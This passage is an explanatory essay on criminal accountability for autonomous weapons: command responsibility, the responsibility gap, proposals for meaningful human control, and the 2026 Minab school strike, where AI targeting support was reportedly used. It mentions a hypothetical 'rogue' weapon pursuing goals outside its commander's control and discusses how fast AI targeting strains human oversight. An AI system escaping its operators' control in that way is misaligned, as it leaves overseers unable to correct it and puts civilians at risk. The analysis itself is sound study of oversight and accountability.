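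Article 28 also requires that the crimes happened "as a result" of the failure to exercise proper control. Judges disagreed about this link in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom the court convicted in 2016 and acquitted on appeal in 2018. Some wanted a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes, and others saw no need for a causal link. Buchan and Tsagourias would find the link wherever a commander could have prevented a crime but did not, for example by leaving a known software fault uncorrected.

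None of this is a particular problem when soldiers use an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. If an operator deliberately sends a munition to a refugee camp and the commander ignores it, the operator is the subordinate who committed the crime, using the weapon only as a means.

### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon can itself be a commander's subordinate. They reason that, like a soldier, it makes some decisions independently within an organised system of command and control. Commanders can give it orders, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it, and courts look for much the same powers when deciding whether a commander controlled troops. Commanders control soldiers through training and discipline, but control weapons through technical means.

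A machine cannot form criminal intent in any ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether it can commit the crime for which the commander would answer. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two solutions. The first is to say that a weapon "knows" a circumstance when it senses it, and is "certain" of a consequence when its code fixes that consequence in advance. The second, which they prefer, is to treat the wrongful act alone as the crime. They compare this to the case of a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may be innocent, but a commander who could have prevented the killing is still responsible.

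If a weapon counts as a subordinate, its commander takes on duties. Before use, the commander must make sure that the weapon has been tested and has limits on time and area, and must understand it well enough to step in. The commander must also scrutinise what it reports, and may not plead ignorance of technology. After a wrongful attack, the commander must have the fault corrected or withdraw the weapon until it is. If a software update improves recognition of civilian objects, the commander must install it, and commanders who allow automatic updates must limit what those updates may change.

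Buchan and Tsagourias would extend the duty to a commander who takes over later. This conflicts with existing case law, which has required the crime to have happened while the accused was in command. Their argument is stronger for weapons than for troops, because a new brigade commander who inherits 60 munitions with a known fault can withdraw them all in one morning.

The text of the law poses a serious difficulty for the theory. Article 28 refers to crimes committed by "forces" under a commander's control, and most readers would take forces to mean people. The Rome Statute also requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly, without extending it by analogy. Buchan and Tsagourias call the relationship between commander and weapon "analogous" to that between commander and soldier, and a defence lawyer would quote this to argue that the theory depends on such an extension.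 The American position that the law of armed conflict binds persons and not weapons supports the same objection, since something with no legal duties is hard to describe as committing a crime.

Command responsibility also requires effective control, which weakens as a weapon's autonomy increases. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It worked inside a network with no internet connection, so whoever sent it could not call it back. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that control over such a weapon is questionable, and that a commander has no effective control over a "rogue" weapon pursuing goals outside the commander's framework. Although people would most want someone to answer for a rogue weapon, command responsibility cannot arise in that case.

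They reply that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon where nobody could control it or reliably predict its behaviour. That is sensible, but it places the fault in the decision to launch. Nobody needs to treat the munition as a subordinate in order to blame a commander for launching it carelessly. An offence of negligently using a weapon would cover the same conduct more directly, though a legislature would have to create it where existing military offences are too narrow.

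The table shows how these rules would apply to a munition that attacks an airport's weather radar. The entries are inferences from the legal tests and assume a court that applies the Rome Statute.

| What happened | Commander directly liable? | Command responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| The commander knowingly chose the civilian radar | Yes | Not needed |
| An operator knowingly chose it; the commander knew and did nothing | Only if the commander knowingly assisted | Yes, with the operator as subordinate |
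| The munition chose it; an unread report had warned of this error | Probably not | Only if a weapon can be a subordinate |
| The munition chose it; tests were sound and nobody had any warning | No | No |

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Philosophers call the situation in the last row a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, arguing that people cannot fairly answer for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), which considers whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. Sparrow argued that the programmer is not to blame if the weapon's choices go beyond what any programmer could foresee, especially if the army knew of that risk when it bought the weapon. The commander did not choose the target, and the more autonomous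 the weapon is, the less its choice follows from the orders. The machine did choose the target, but it cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The responsibility gap argument applies only when a weapon behaves unpredictably and the people using it are not at fault. Many mistakes by actual weapons don't meet both conditions. If a seeker confuses buses with troop carriers in testing, its mistakes are predictable, and a person who sends it down a busy road is at fault. Even when no one is to blame, investigators may still know exactly what happened. The gap is therefore narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest, but a careful army using a complicated weapon could still cause harm for which no one is to blame.

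Miller's reply in 2021 was to define meaningful human control by what a commander needs in order to exercise responsible command. An autonomous weapon would have to let commanders do three things:

1. Understand its capabilities and limitations, and pass this information to their forces.
2. Limit, at a minimum, the time and space in which it operates.
3. Effectively investigate why it took an unexpected action.

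The first two largely match what American policy already requires on training and on limits of time and area. In Miller's example, a commander keeps a tank-hunting weapon on roads far from towns and sends helicopters with human pilots to cover the towns.

The third requirement addresses the responsibility gap. Miller accepts legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's 2016 point that a commander who took every reasonable measure is not liable for an unforeseeable act by the weapon. But the act is unforeseeable only the first time. Miller compares it with a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray through an unexpected fault. The deaths are tragic, but probably no one has committed a crime. However, a commander who keeps using the bombs in risky conditions without finding out why one went astray could be criminally liable.

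This is a good answer for faults that repeat, but it leaves nobody to blame for the harm to the first victims, and there may be more of them than Miller allows. Suppose an army launches 50 munitions a week and an inquiry takes 12 weeks. The army will launch another 600 before the inquiry ends, and if the fault affects one flight in 200, about three of those will go wrong. Whether those attacks were foreseeable depends on how similar they look to the first. A munition that attacks a bus in rain and an ambulance in fog may have one fault or two, and a software update may introduce another. The commander could avoid the problem by suspending the weapon until the inquiry ends, but that is hard to order in the middle of a battle.

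Investigation also requires software whose choices people can explain. Miller concedes that without such software, a commander may have to restrict the weapon severely or give it up. Replaying recorded data would help because it can identify when a weapon fails, even if it doesn't establish why. The proposal also relies on the armed forces to investigate themselves promptly and in good faith, and it cannot make them do so.

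Crootof proposed a regime of "war torts", under which a state would compensate people its weapons injured, whether or not anyone had committed a crime. Compensation would reach the victims in the last row of the table and give governments a financial reason to buy safer weapons. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to be responsible. A rich state might also treat the payments as a running cost.

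Others look for responsibility among the people who built or approved the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias think a programmer outside the chain of command could share command responsibility in very exceptional cases, if the programmer determined how the weapon behaves and the commander relied on that without question. They exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon for service from command responsibility. These people would answer under other rules, such as the civil law on negligence. A problem remains when fault is spread across many people, such as a tester, an engineer and three senior officials who were each a little careless, but not careless enough to convict.

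### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. AI helped American forces produce targets that day, but people decided what to attack. The case therefore concerns decision support, and no published account describes the missile as an autonomous weapon.

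The number of dead is uncertain. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, and KEYT reports Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

There is much less doubt about the site. The school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Air Force Times reports that Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had once been inside the base's perimeter and that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

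There is good evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike, but as of September the military had still not formally acknowledged it, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. Hürriyet Daily News reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure, then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings.

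Accounts of the cause come mostly from unnamed officials:

- Years earlier, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site, but others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this to the Los Angeles Times.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting platform contained alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three sources who spoke to CNN.
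- An unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).
- People were at fault and AI was not, according to the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because both the software and the people contribute when an old record passes through fast software to a person who does not question it. The most important detail to settle is whether the officer who approved the target saw the alerts. If the officer saw a warning and dismissed it, the fault is largely that officer's, or that of whoever set the pace. If the warning was in a part of the system the officer never opened, the designers and trainers bear more of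 the responsibility. A recording of the officer's screen, if one exists, would help to show which happened.

The AI system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and strike planning in a single program. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said it helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. The system also reportedly contained Anthropic's model, Claude. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. None of these accounts establishes that Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had done so.

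Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Palantir has an obvious interest in denying fault, and outsiders cannot test its statement while the findings are secret. Amodei's statement is probably accurate about who decides, but it leaves out what information the human had. His uncertainty about Claude's role also means that investigators cannot count on a supplier to know how the armed forces used its model, which makes the Pentagon's own records more important.

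As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, received the results in April. KEYT reports that an official told CNN the later delay occurred because investigators needed to look further, as the failures went back years and involved several layers. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon meant to wait until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. The official's explanation is plausible for a complicated case, but it does not explain why the Pentagon withheld even a summary of what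 investigators had established by April.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*; Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). According to Anzalone, the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the United States had targeted the building intentionally. An attacker with an old map could still aim at the building without knowing that it was a school. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

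If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, a conviction would be difficult. Direct liability for attacking civilians requires that someone knew the building was a school or was virtually certain that civilians would die. Command responsibility requires a crime by subordinates, and careless analysts may not have committed one. Human Rights Watch sees a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would put the United States in breach of the law of armed conflict but would not by itself make any individual a criminal. Commanders who ignored warnings could still face discipline or a charge of dereliction of duty. People made every decision that led to this strike, and nine months later the public still did not know whether anyone would be held accountable.

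Some critics blame the pace of the strikes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 reviewers had been on duty throughout, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one person's time. But staff can validate fixed targets long before a war begins, and the wall around the school had stood for about ten years, so there had been plenty of time to check this target.

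Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Software that compares old and new satellite images could well have flagged the wall and the separate entrance. Its alerts will help only if someone must resolve each one before a strike, since the reported alerts in February did not stop anyone. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.
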